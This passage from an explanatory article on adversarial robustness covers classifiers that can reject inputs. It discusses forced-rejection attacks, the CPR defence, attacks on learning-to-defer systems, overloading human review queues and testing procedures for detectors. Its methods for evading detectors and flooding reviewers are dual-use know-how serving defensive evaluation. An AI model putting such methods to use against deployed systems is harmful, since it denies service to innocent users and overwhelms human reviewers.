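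If the system accepts a version within ε of the original input and labels it wrongly, the base classifier must give the same wrong label to every point within δε of that version, because otherwise the system would have rejected it. One such point lies a fraction δ of the way back to the original input, since that distance is at most δε. This point is at most (1 − δ)ε from the original input, so the base classifier fails within (1 − δ)ε.

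Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two labels, but both steps also work for more than two. For each α, they also construct a simple example, with δ chosen to make the two distances equal, in which no classifier can beat the bound.

Increasing δ makes (1 − δ)ε smaller, which protects against accepted errors. It also makes (α + δ)ε larger, which exposes more inputs to forced rejection. If α is above 1 − δ, the system may do worse than the base classifier alone.

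In Chen and colleagues' example, the base classifier makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, and all of them are at least 3ε/4 from the boundary. With δ = 1/4, the system rejects anything within ε/4 of the boundary. A change of up to ε/2 leaves every input at least ε/4 away, so the system still labels it correctly. Larger changes may cause the system to reject an input but never to accept it with the wrong label.

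If ε is 8 brightness steps, the closest inputs are 6 steps from the boundary. An attacker who needed 6 steps to get a wrong label from the base classifier can now force a rejection with slightly more than 4 steps, but cannot get a wrong label accepted even with all 8.

Real data include inputs much closer to the boundary. Suppose that, of 100 inputs, 20 are within 0.75ε of it, 30 are between 0.75ε and ε, 20 are between ε and 1.25ε, and 30 are further away. An attacker with the full budget can make the base classifier mislabel 50 of them. With δ = 1/4, the attacker can cause accepted errors on only 20 but force rejections on 70. The rule prevents 30 wrong labels, but it also lets the attacker block correct answers on 20 inputs that the base classifier would have labelled correctly even under attack.

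### Consistent prediction-based rejection

A neural network's decision boundary has no simple formula, so Chen and colleagues approximate the rule with the check for disagreement described earlier, a defence they call consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). CPR searches near each input for a point that the base classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one.

The "consistency radius" corresponds to δε and limits how far the search may change any pixel. Chen and colleagues chose it so that CPR would reject about the same share of correctly classified validation images as the systems with a confidence threshold. The resulting radius was 0.1 on MNIST, a third of the smaller attack budget, and 0.0055 on the other two datasets, about 18% of the smaller budget there.

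The table compares CPR with an ordinary confidence threshold, both on base models trained with TRADES. The figures are total robust losses, so lower is better. The step loss counts rejections after changes of up to a tenth of the budget, and the ramp loss uses t = 2.

| Dataset and budget | Threshold, step loss | CPR, step loss | Threshold, ramp loss | CPR, ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.061 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.130 |
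| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.133 | 1.000 | 0.208 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.472 | 0.380 | 0.475 | 0.390 |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 0.874 | 0.813 | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.503 | 0.438 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.849 | 0.781 | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Of the other systems, only CCAT beat TRADES with a threshold on these measures, and only in ramp loss on MNIST at the larger budget, where it scored 0.955. CPR therefore did better than all five other systems in every case but one.

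The exception is the ramp loss on MNIST at the smaller budget. CPR's loss was 0.130 with the TRADES model and 0.133 with the AT model, compared with 0.075 for TRADES with a threshold. Chen and colleagues explain that MNIST images with small changes are easy to classify correctly, and that CPR tends to reject images with larger changes, which the ramp loss penalises.

This exception matters more than the other rows to an owner worried about denial of service. The next table shows results at the smaller budget when every rejection counts as a failure. The first two numeric columns give the share of images that keep their correct label under attack, and the last gives CPR's robust accuracy with detection.

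| Dataset and base model | Correct label kept, no reject option | Correct label kept, with CPR | CPR, rejections of altered images free |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AT | 84.7% | at most 12.3% | 96.1% |
| MNIST, TRADES | 89.3% | at most 0.4% | 95.8% |
| SVHN, AT | 45.1% | at most 42.6% | 55.8% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 52.0% | at most 51.0% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10, AT | 47.6% | at most 44.4% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 48.7% | at most 45.9% | 57.1% |

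On MNIST, adding CPR to the TRADES model raised robust accuracy with detection by 6.5 percentage points, but it also let the attacker stop the model from answering correctly on almost every image. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, adding CPR reduced correct answers under attack by only 1 to 3 points.

The theorem explains most of this difference. An attacker with a budget of ε can force a rejection on any input whose distance from the boundary is within ε plus the consistency radius. On MNIST that sum is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and both base models mislabeled every test image at 0.4. On CIFAR-10 the radius adds only 1.4 brightness steps to the attacker's budget of 8.

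The wide radius also explains CPR's best result. At a budget of 0.4 on MNIST, an ideal version of CPR would accept a wrong label only if the base classifier failed within 0.3. The TRADES model failed on 10.7% of images at 0.3, and CPR's step loss at 0.4 was 13.3%. That loss is slightly above the theorem's bound, so either CPR's search missed some nearby disagreements or the attack on the base model missed some wrong labels.

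CPR resists forced rejection when the attacker can make only small changes. On MNIST at the smaller budget, the TRADES version failed on 42 of 1,000 images when rejecting an altered image did not count as a failure. Counting rejections after changes of up to 0.06 as failures raised this to 43.

A wider radius or a longer search helps CPR avoid accepting misclassified images, but can make it reject more altered images. A wider radius also makes it reject more unaltered images. Chen and colleagues tried radii from 0.05 to 0.2 on MNIST. An owner who expects denial-of-service attacks has reason to choose a smaller radius than they did.

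CPR also slows the system down on every input, even when no one is attacking. An ordinary classifier runs one forward pass through the network, while CPR runs two and adds 10 gradient steps, or 20 on MNIST, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, a common rule of thumb, CPR needs about 32 times as much computation as the base classifier on CIFAR-10 and 62 times as much on MNIST. That could be acceptable for a medical scan but difficult for a camera that must process many frames a second.

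### The base classifier and the threshold

A reject option cannot correct the base classifier's wrong labels, so no threshold can bring the share of lost answers below the base classifier's robust error. For the TRADES model on CIFAR-10, that minimum is 51.3% at the smaller budget, and only a more robust base classifier would lower it.

The base model matters even for very small changes. These made CCAT fail on nearly all the MNIST images but barely affected AT and TRADES, although all three used the same kind of confidence threshold.

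The threshold can still matter more than the choice between two robust models. With no reject option, replacing AT with TRADES raised the share of MNIST images that kept their correct label by less than 5 points. Adding CPR to either model lowered that share by more than 70 points.

Loosening the threshold makes forced rejection harder because the attacker has to move an input further. In the linear example, this gain came with an equal loss of protection against accepted errors. Rusert's confidence check similarly loosens rejection by ignoring a detector's flag when the classifier is confident, and it also let more real attacks through.

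With the AT model on CIFAR-10, the threshold gave more protection against ordinary mistakes than against attacks. Without a threshold, the model labelled 84.8% of unaltered images correctly and 15.2% wrongly. With one, it labelled 78.8% correctly and 8.2% wrongly, and rejected 13.0%. The threshold therefore withheld about seven wrong answers and six right ones per 100 images. Under attack at the smaller budget, it reduced the failure rate only from 52.4% to 50.0%, even though rejecting altered images carried no penalty.

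An owner gives up more by removing CPR, so the decision depends on how harmful a forced rejection is. Suppose it is c times as bad as any other failure. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget, the TRADES model alone fails on 51.3% of images. With CPR, 42.9% fail even if rejecting altered images doesn't count as a failure, and the attacker can force rejections on at least another 11.2%. The totals are equal when 42.9 + 11.2c = 51.3, or c = 0.75.

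The same calculation for MNIST gives a break-even c of about 0.07. An owner who considers a refusal a tenth as harmful as a wrong label would do better with CPR on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. But if the attacker's budget on MNIST is 0.4, the TRADES model alone fails on every image, and CPR is worth using at any c below 1. These values come from 1,000 images and a single training run per model.

A designer could instead train the classifier with a loss that penalizes forced rejection. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) defines such a loss for two-label classifiers. The loss on an input is 1 if the attacker can cause a misclassification that isn't rejected, d (between 0 and 0.5) if the attacker can only force a rejection, and 0 otherwise.

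This loss jumps between fixed values, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. The usual remedy is to minimise a smoother substitute, often a convex one, whose bowl shape makes the lowest point easy to find. Shah and colleagues prove that no convex substitute works reliably for linear classifiers, because a classifier can come close to minimising the substitute without coming close to minimising the real loss. They propose two non-convex substitutes but test them only on synthetic data, so it is unclear whether these would help a neural network.

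### What the system does after a rejection

The harm from a rejection also depends on what happens next. The system can pass the input to a fallback model, which gives the user an answer immediately. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does this when one of its safeguards flags a request. However, an attacker may find a change that makes the main system reject an input and also makes the fallback mislabel it, so the user gets a wrong answer instead of a rejection.

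A fallback is safer if it uses information that the attacker cannot easily alter. For example, a car that rejects a speed-limit sign could look up the limit on a stored map. Tramèr's search for a nearby accepted input would in theory be guaranteed to recover the right label, but it is too slow to use.

Another option is to ask for a new input. If someone has altered a medical scan on its way to the classifier, the hospital can send the original again by a different route. Frichette's advice to reset a conversation after a refusal follows the same idea. A new input does not help when the alteration is on the object or the camera, because every new photograph will include it. A car's camera photographs a sign from many distances and angles, and a change that works in one frame may fail in the next, but an attacker can search for a change that works in many.

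A person who reviews the rejected input will usually give the right answer, because an alteration small enough to escape notice rarely changes how a person interprets the input. Human review therefore suits this kind of attack best when time allows. However, it is also the slowest and most expensive response, and reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases.

The system can also fall back on a safe default, such as driving at a cautious speed. This needs no second model and no staff, so an attacker cannot exhaust it. But the attacker knows in advance what the system will do and may want that result, for example to slow traffic on a particular road. A default that is safe in one place may also be dangerous in another, such as stopping in a car park versus the fast lane of a motorway.

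Combining these responses reduces the weaknesses of each. For example, the car could keep to a cautious speed while it takes more photographs and checks the map, and alert the driver only if the sources conflict.

### A review queue with fixed capacity

Forced rejections can give human reviewers more work than they can handle. In an invented example, a bank's classifier checks 2,000 photographed documents an hour and rejects 2% of unaltered ones, which sends 40 an hour to reviewers who can handle 60.

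An attacker then alters some of the customers' documents before they reach the bank, and the system rejects half of the altered ones. If the attacker alters n documents an hour, the reviewers receive 0.02 × (2,000 − n) + 0.5n cases an hour, or 40 + 0.48n.

| Documents altered per hour | Cases sent to review per hour | Backlog after 8 hours | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | – |
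| 40 | 59 | 0 | – |
| 60 | 69 | 70 | 1.2 hours |
| 100 | 88 | 224 | 3.7 hours |

The backlog starts to grow when the attacker alters about 42 documents an hour, or 2% of the total. The table uses averages, but cases arrive unevenly, so delays would begin below that rate. Once the attack stops, the reviewers can clear only 20 backlogged cases an hour, so a backlog of 224 would take about 11 more hours.

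Most of the harm can fall on people whose documents the attacker never touched. With 100 altered documents an hour, 38 of the 88 cases come from ordinary false alarms, and those customers wait as long as everyone else. The bank could limit how many cases one sender may add to the queue, but a limit does not work if the attacker alters documents from many honest customers.

If the bank loosens the threshold so that the system rejects 1% of unaltered documents and 30% of altered ones, the reviewers receive 49 cases an hour and the backlog stops growing. But the system also accepts more wrong labels, which may be what the attacker wanted.

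A fixed cost per rejection is misleading when review capacity is limited. One more case has little effect when the reviewers are idle, but delays everyone behind it when they are busy. For this reason, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language-model systems that can pass questions to human experts, makes the cost of deferral depend on the state of the system.

### Attacks on systems that defer to experts

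In "learning to defer", the designer trains a rule that either lets a model answer or passes the input to an expert who is more likely to be right. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) tested this approach on photographs, offensive language and chest X-rays. An attacker who can influence the rule can choose whether the model or the expert handles an input.

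Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked systems that assign each input to a main model or to one of several experts. They used one attack meant to cause any bad assignment and another meant to send the input to a particular expert. They suggest that a specialist paid per case could profit from the second attack, which gives attackers another motive for overloading a reviewer.

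The main experiment used CIFAR-100 and three simulated experts. Each expert was 94% likely to be right on its own categories and guessed on the rest. The first knew 58 of the 100 categories, the second 47 and the third only 5. The attack used PGD to alter the image that the assignment rule received, while the answers of the main model and the experts were held fixed. This is a fair assumption for people, who can usually still recognize a slightly altered image, but less so for the main model.

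Montreuil and colleagues also tested a defence called SARD. It trains the assignment rule with a penalty for how much small changes to an image can shift the rule's scores for the model and the experts. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system.

| Attacker's aim | Without SARD | With SARD | Accuracy of the chosen model or expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% | – |
| Any bad assignment | 17.2% | 49.8% | – |
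| Send to the main model | 61.1% | 64.8% | 61.0% |
| Send to expert 1 | 54.4% | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| Send to expert 2 | 45.4% | 62.1% | 45.1% |
| Send to expert 3 | 13.4% | 64.8% | 5.8% |

The experiment measured accuracy but not how many inputs each expert received. Without SARD, when an attack targeted expert 1 or expert 2, the system's accuracy was almost the same as that expert's alone, probably because the attack sent nearly every image to that expert. The attack on expert 3 probably sent it roughly 90% of the images, assuming accuracy on the rest was unchanged. A human expert who received that many images would face an impossible workload.

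SARD prevented most of this misdirection but lowered accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when there was no attack. In another experiment, on detecting objects in photographs, the drop was much smaller. The system's score without an attack fell from 44.4 to 43.9, and its score under attack rose from between 10 and 20 to about 39. The main model alone scored 39.5, so SARD may have protected the system partly by keeping most of the attacked images away from the experts, which would save the experts' time but lose the benefit of having them.

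All the experts in these experiments were simulations or trained models, and none had limited capacity. The scoring also penalized experts only for wrong answers, so an attack that sent thousands of easy images to an expert who labelled them correctly would have appeared harmless.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues attacked systems whose assignment rule was trained after the model and experts were fixed. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to systems that train the model and the rule together. An attacker can alter an input to such a system to change the model's label, the decision to defer, or both.

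## How should detection-based defences be tested?

A defence that can reject inputs can fail in two ways, so an evaluator has to attack it twice, once to get wrong labels accepted and once to force rejections. A full test could work as follows:

1. Set the rejection threshold on clean validation data, for example so that the system rejects 5% of the images. Do not change it afterwards.
2. Attack the base model without its reject option, and count the images it mislabels.
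3. Attack the complete system for accepted errors, by looking for wrong labels that stay below the threshold.
4. Attack the complete system for rejections, by raising the rejection score whatever the label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at several budgets, from a single brightness step up to a budget so large that the attacks ought to succeed.
6. Report the clean rejection rate, the accepted errors and the maximum rejection rate together, next to the errors of the base model.

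The threshold has to stay fixed across attacks because a designer who changed it for each one could report two good figures that no single system achieves together.

The base model shows what the reject option has gained and lost. The following results are invented.

| Largest change to any pixel | Base model gives a wrong label | System accepts a wrong label | Attacker can force a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
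| 0 | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| 1/255 | 12% | 5% | 30% |
| 4/255 | 35% | 14% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 55% | 25% | 92% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the reject option cuts wrong labels from 55% to 25%, and many papers would report only that result. But the attacker can also force rejections on 92% of the images. For at least 37% of all images, the attacker can force a rejection where the base model would have kept the right label under the same attack. Even at 1/255, a change nobody would notice, this share is at least 18%.

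### Comparing two defences by cost

An owner who has these figures still has to decide which failure matters more. Suppose two defences, A and B, use the same base model and reject the same share of clean inputs. Suppose also that a rejection does 1 unit of damage and an accepted error does either 10 or 2. The last two columns give the highest average damage per input that the attacker can cause. These figures are also invented.

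| System | Accepted errors | Maximum rejection rate | Worst damage if an error costs 10 | Worst damage if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 10% | 95% | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Defence B | 30% | 40% | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Base model alone | 45% | 0% | 4.5 | 0.9 |

The calculation assumes that the attacker pursues one aim at a time and picks the more damaging one. If an error counts as 10 units of damage and a rejection as 1, an attacker facing defence A does 10% × 10 = 1.0 units of damage by causing errors or 95% × 1 = 0.95 by forcing rejections. The worst damage is therefore 1.0 for A and 3.0 for defence B, so A is clearly better.

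If an error has a weight of only 2, the attacker does more damage to A by forcing rejections, and the damage is 0.95. Causing errors still does more damage to B, but only 0.6. B is now the better defence, and A is slightly worse than having no reject option. A becomes the better defence when an error has more than about 3.2 times the weight of a rejection.

An attacker who can choose the more harmful aim for each input will do more damage. How much more depends on how many inputs are vulnerable to both failures. If an error is weighted 10, the damage is between 1.85 and 1.9 for A and between 3.1 and 3.4 for B. If it is weighted 2, the ranges are 1.05 to 1.1 for A and 0.7 to 1.0 for B. The ranking of A and B doesn't change at either weight, but B might no longer beat the base model when an error is weighted 2.

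### Weak attacks in earlier tests

These tests require strong attacks. The highest rejection rate measured is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so a low figure may just mean that the attack was weak. Researchers testing for accepted errors have repeatedly mistaken a weak attack for a strong defence. Far fewer people have tried to force rejections, so a low measured rejection rate deserves at least as much suspicion.

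In a 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, mainly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, who knew everything about it, or who knew only how its designers had trained it. Attackers with full knowledge could evade all ten detectors.

One of the ten detectors adds an eleventh class to a classifier of handwritten digits and trains it to recognise adversarial examples. It flagged 98.5% of the altered images when the attack was designed to fool only the classifier. An attack designed to fool the detector too succeeded every time, and the average change to the images, measured by Euclidean distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

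The 98.5% detection rate also shows that the system is vulnerable to denial of service, which Carlini and Wagner did not discuss. The altered images started as legitimate digits, so an attacker who altered someone else's digits in the same way would have denied that person an answer 98.5% of the time. In general, a detection rate measured on altered legitimate images is a lower bound on the maximum rejection rate for those images at that size of change, because each flagged image is a version that the system rejects.

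Another detector runs each image through the network many times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier and detector combined into a single function, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

They traced the failure to their objective, which used a constant to balance the size of the change to the input against the attack's success. The detector's measure of variation changed by such large factors that no constant worked well. They then took several fixed versions of the randomised network and searched for a change that made them all assign the same wrong label. This attack fooled the system 98% of the time.

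To force a rejection, an attacker would need to make the versions disagree. Maximising the measure of variation directly could run into the same trouble, so a low success rate would be weak evidence that the defence resists such attacks. A better attack might narrow the gap between the two highest raw label scores until the random changes are enough to switch the label.

Carlini and Wagner advised designers to use strong iterative attacks, to assume that the attacker knows the defence, and to report the detection rate at a clean false positive rate of 1%. They also advised against testing only on MNIST. One detector had worked there because the border pixels of the images are nearly always black and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. An attacker could probably trigger that detector easily by brightening the border. But the advice covers only evasion, and none of their attacks tried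 to cause a rejection.

### The re-test of Deep Neural Rejection

Deep Neural Rejection, the layer-based defence described earlier, is a useful case because its designers attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Sotgiu and colleagues also warned that if accuracy stays above zero at very large budgets, the attack may have failed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) showed that the original evaluation was nevertheless faulty. Sotgiu and three others from the original team took part in the re-test.

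The problem was that the attack moved each pixel in proportion to the gradient, instead of in fixed steps as standard PGD does. The defence's label scores flatten out far from the training images, so the gradient there is close to zero and the attack almost stops. With a step size of 0.3 and a gradient of 0.0001, for example, a pixel moves by only 0.0015 in 50 rounds, about a twentieth of a budget of 8/255. The system also rejects images in this flat region, so an attack meant to find a misclassified image that the system accepts could get stuck among rejected ones.

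Pintor and colleagues re-ran this kind of attack on 100 images at a budget of 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 75%. The attack had not converged on any of the images. On ten images, they removed the limit on the size of the change, and the attack still failed every time. When they then allowed more rounds and changed the objective to keep the attack out of the reject class, robust accuracy fell to 3%.

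The 75% figure does not come from the original paper, in which Sotgiu and colleagues tried several step sizes and limited the Euclidean distance. Even so, a drop of 72 points shows how far a flawed attack can mislead an evaluator who believes it is adaptive.

For denial of service, getting stuck among rejected images would have been a success. Pintor and colleagues do not report how many of the 75 images the system had rejected, so their results do not give a maximum rejection rate. An attack that seeks rejection can instead get stuck among clean images if the rejection score is flat around them. For example, if the score is almost exactly zero for every ordinary image, the attack may never make any progress, and the detector will appear impossible to trigger.

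### Checking an attack that seeks rejection

Pintor and colleagues propose six automatic checks that detect when an attack has failed for technical reasons. They designed the checks for attacks meant to cause wrong labels, but each has a close equivalent for attacks meant to cause rejection.

| Warning sign | Remedy for ordinary attacks | Equivalent for attacks that seek rejection |
|---|---|---|
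| The gradient is zero or unavailable | Attack the raw scores, or use a smooth substitute for the step that blocks the gradient | Attack the rejection score, not the yes-or-no decision |
| The loss jumps between almost identical inputs | Average the gradient over many slightly altered copies | Average the gradient of the rejection score |
| The attack finds a successful input, then moves on and returns a failure | Keep the best input found | Check for ⊥ after every round |
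| The loss is still improving when the attack stops | Use more rounds or a different step size | Continue until the rejection score levels off |
| The attack works on a substitute model but not on the defence | Attack the defence itself, or improve the substitute | Attack the complete system, including its rejection rule |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the objective or the starting point | Start from an input that the system already rejects |

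Checking for vanishing gradients matters for any system with a confidence threshold. If a model's confidence is 0.99999999, 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1, and the gradient can vanish. The attack then fails, even if a small change to the image would lower the confidence. One defence that Pintor and colleagues tested appeared to have a robust accuracy of 95% for a similar reason. This fell to 1% when they attacked its raw scores.

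The third problem seems basic, but Pintor and colleagues found it in four widely used attack libraries. It could matter even more when testing rejection, because an attack can enter the rejection region in one round and leave it on the other side in the next, and an evaluator who tests only the final image would miss the rejection.

Stopping an attack too early can be just as misleading. The original evaluation of another defence used only 10 rounds of PGD. Pintor and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 48% with that attack and 0% with 100 rounds.

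Removing the limit on how much an attacker can change an image is a way to check the attack, because the correct result is known in advance. An attacker with no limit can replace the image with any other, including one that the system rejects. So if the system rejects any image, its maximum rejection rate must be 100%. A measured rate of 80% would show that the attack had failed on the other 20% of images.

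A budget of half the brightness range gives a similar check. The attacker can then turn every image into the same plain grey square, and a deterministic system will always give that square the same output. If that output is ⊥, the maximum rejection rate is 100%. If it is a label, and the test set has ten equally common labels, the accepted-error rate is at least 90%. An evaluator who measures less than 90% for both rates at this budget has used a weak attack.

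If a system's confidence threshold is at least 1/2, the evaluator can also check that the rejection attack succeeds on at least as many correctly labelled images as the error attack. By the proof given earlier, if an attacker can turn a correct answer into an accepted error, the system must reject some image on the straight line between the original and the altered version. Suppose the error attack succeeds on 300 images that the system first labelled correctly, but the rejection attack succeeds on only 200. The rejection attack has then missed at least 100 images, which the evaluator can find by searching along those lines, without running a new attack.

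Passing every check does not prove that an attack is strong, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge about their six checks. The evaluator should still run several rejection attacks with different objectives, as the earlier MNIST comparison suggests.

### Detector papers from 2025 and 2026

*Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, by Shen, Bi and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes Falcon, a detector for commercial image-recognition services. Falcon adds noise designed for each image and compares the service's output before and after. Adversarial examples tend to lie close to the decision boundary, so the noise should affect them more than clean images. If the output changes too much, the user gets the reply "invalid input".

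Shen and colleagues tested Falcon against ten existing attacks and several adaptive ones. In the main comparisons, it rejected 5% of clean images. On six commercial services, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it caught between 78% and 96% of adversarial examples, depending on the service and the attack. The team measured false positive rates on clean images. Every attack aimed for a wrong label, and none tried to make Falcon reject an image that the service would have labelled correctly.

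The published detection rates still give a lower bound on how often an attacker can force a rejection. One adaptive attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, but only in the parts of the image that mattered most to the classifier. Falcon flagged 90.5% of the resulting images on CIFAR-10 and 98.4% on a ten-category version of ImageNet. So changes of at most 8/255 per pixel were enough to cause a rejection for at least those shares of the images tested, even though the attack was designed to avoid one.

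This does not mean that Falcon made the service less reliable at that budget. The classifier behind it was an ordinary network, and an attacker could probably have caused wrong labels on most of the same images without Falcon. Tests at smaller budgets would be more informative. An attacker could move an image towards the decision boundary without changing its label, so that Falcon's own noise would push it across. Step 4 of the test procedure would show whether this works with changes too small to fool the classifier, which is still an open question.

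Another of Falcon's results may point to a weak attack. Against one adaptive attack, its AUROC fell only from 0.914 at a budget of 8/255 to 0.875 at 75/255, nearly a third of the brightness range. A much larger budget should help a strong attacker a great deal, and by the standard Sotgiu and colleagues proposed, such a flat result is a reason to check the attack, though it does not prove that the attack failed. Shen and colleagues interpret the result as robustness.

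Other recent papers that appeared in earlier sections vary in whether they test forced rejection.

| Paper | What the detector looks for | Does an attack seek rejection of legitimate inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues (Falcon) | Images altered to fool a classifier | No, in the tests described above |
| Zhou and colleagues (HiCert) | Adversarial patches | No, it counts false alerts on clean images |
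| Biswas | Prompt injections | No, it counts false alarms on unattacked text |
| *RODEO* | Unfamiliar images | Yes, but it combines the result with attacks on unfamiliar images |
| *HALO* | Unfamiliar images | Yes, but it reports AUROC instead of a rejection rate |
| Rusert | Manipulated text | Yes, and the share flagged follows from the reported accuracy |

Six papers are too few to show what is normal in the field. Among them, only Rusert's gives a figure close to the maximum rejection rate, and that paper attacks existing detectors instead of proposing a new one.

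### When an evaluator can skip the rejection attack

Testing a defence against the rejection attack is unnecessary if a refusal harms only the attacker. Shen and colleagues omit this test, which is reasonable under their assumption that the adversary submits the altered image. However, they also mention hospitals and banks as buyers of such services, where an attacker might alter someone else's scan or document before it arrives. The test is needed in those cases, and also when flagged images go to a limited number of human reviewers.

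An evaluator can also skip the attack if a rejection does almost no harm. For example, a phone that fails to recognise its owner's face can ask for a passcode, which takes a few seconds. A program that sorts holiday photographs can leave one unsorted. If a hospital radiologist reads every scan and the classifier only suggests what order to read them in, a rejection may cause a short delay.

If a rejection does 1 unit of damage, forcing rejections can do at most 1.0 of damage per input, because the rejection rate cannot exceed 100%. If the attacker can already do that much damage through accepted errors, a rejection attack cannot change the worst case, provided that the attacker pursues one aim at a time. With an accepted-error rate of 10%, Defence A reaches this point when an error does 10 times as much damage as a rejection (10% × 10 = 1.0). If an error does only twice as much damage, the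 accepted-error rate would have to be at least 50%.

Even if refusals don't matter in the setting being tested, the evaluator can report how many altered images the system rejected during the search for ones it would accept and misclassify. Another team can use that count if the system is later deployed where refusals do matter.
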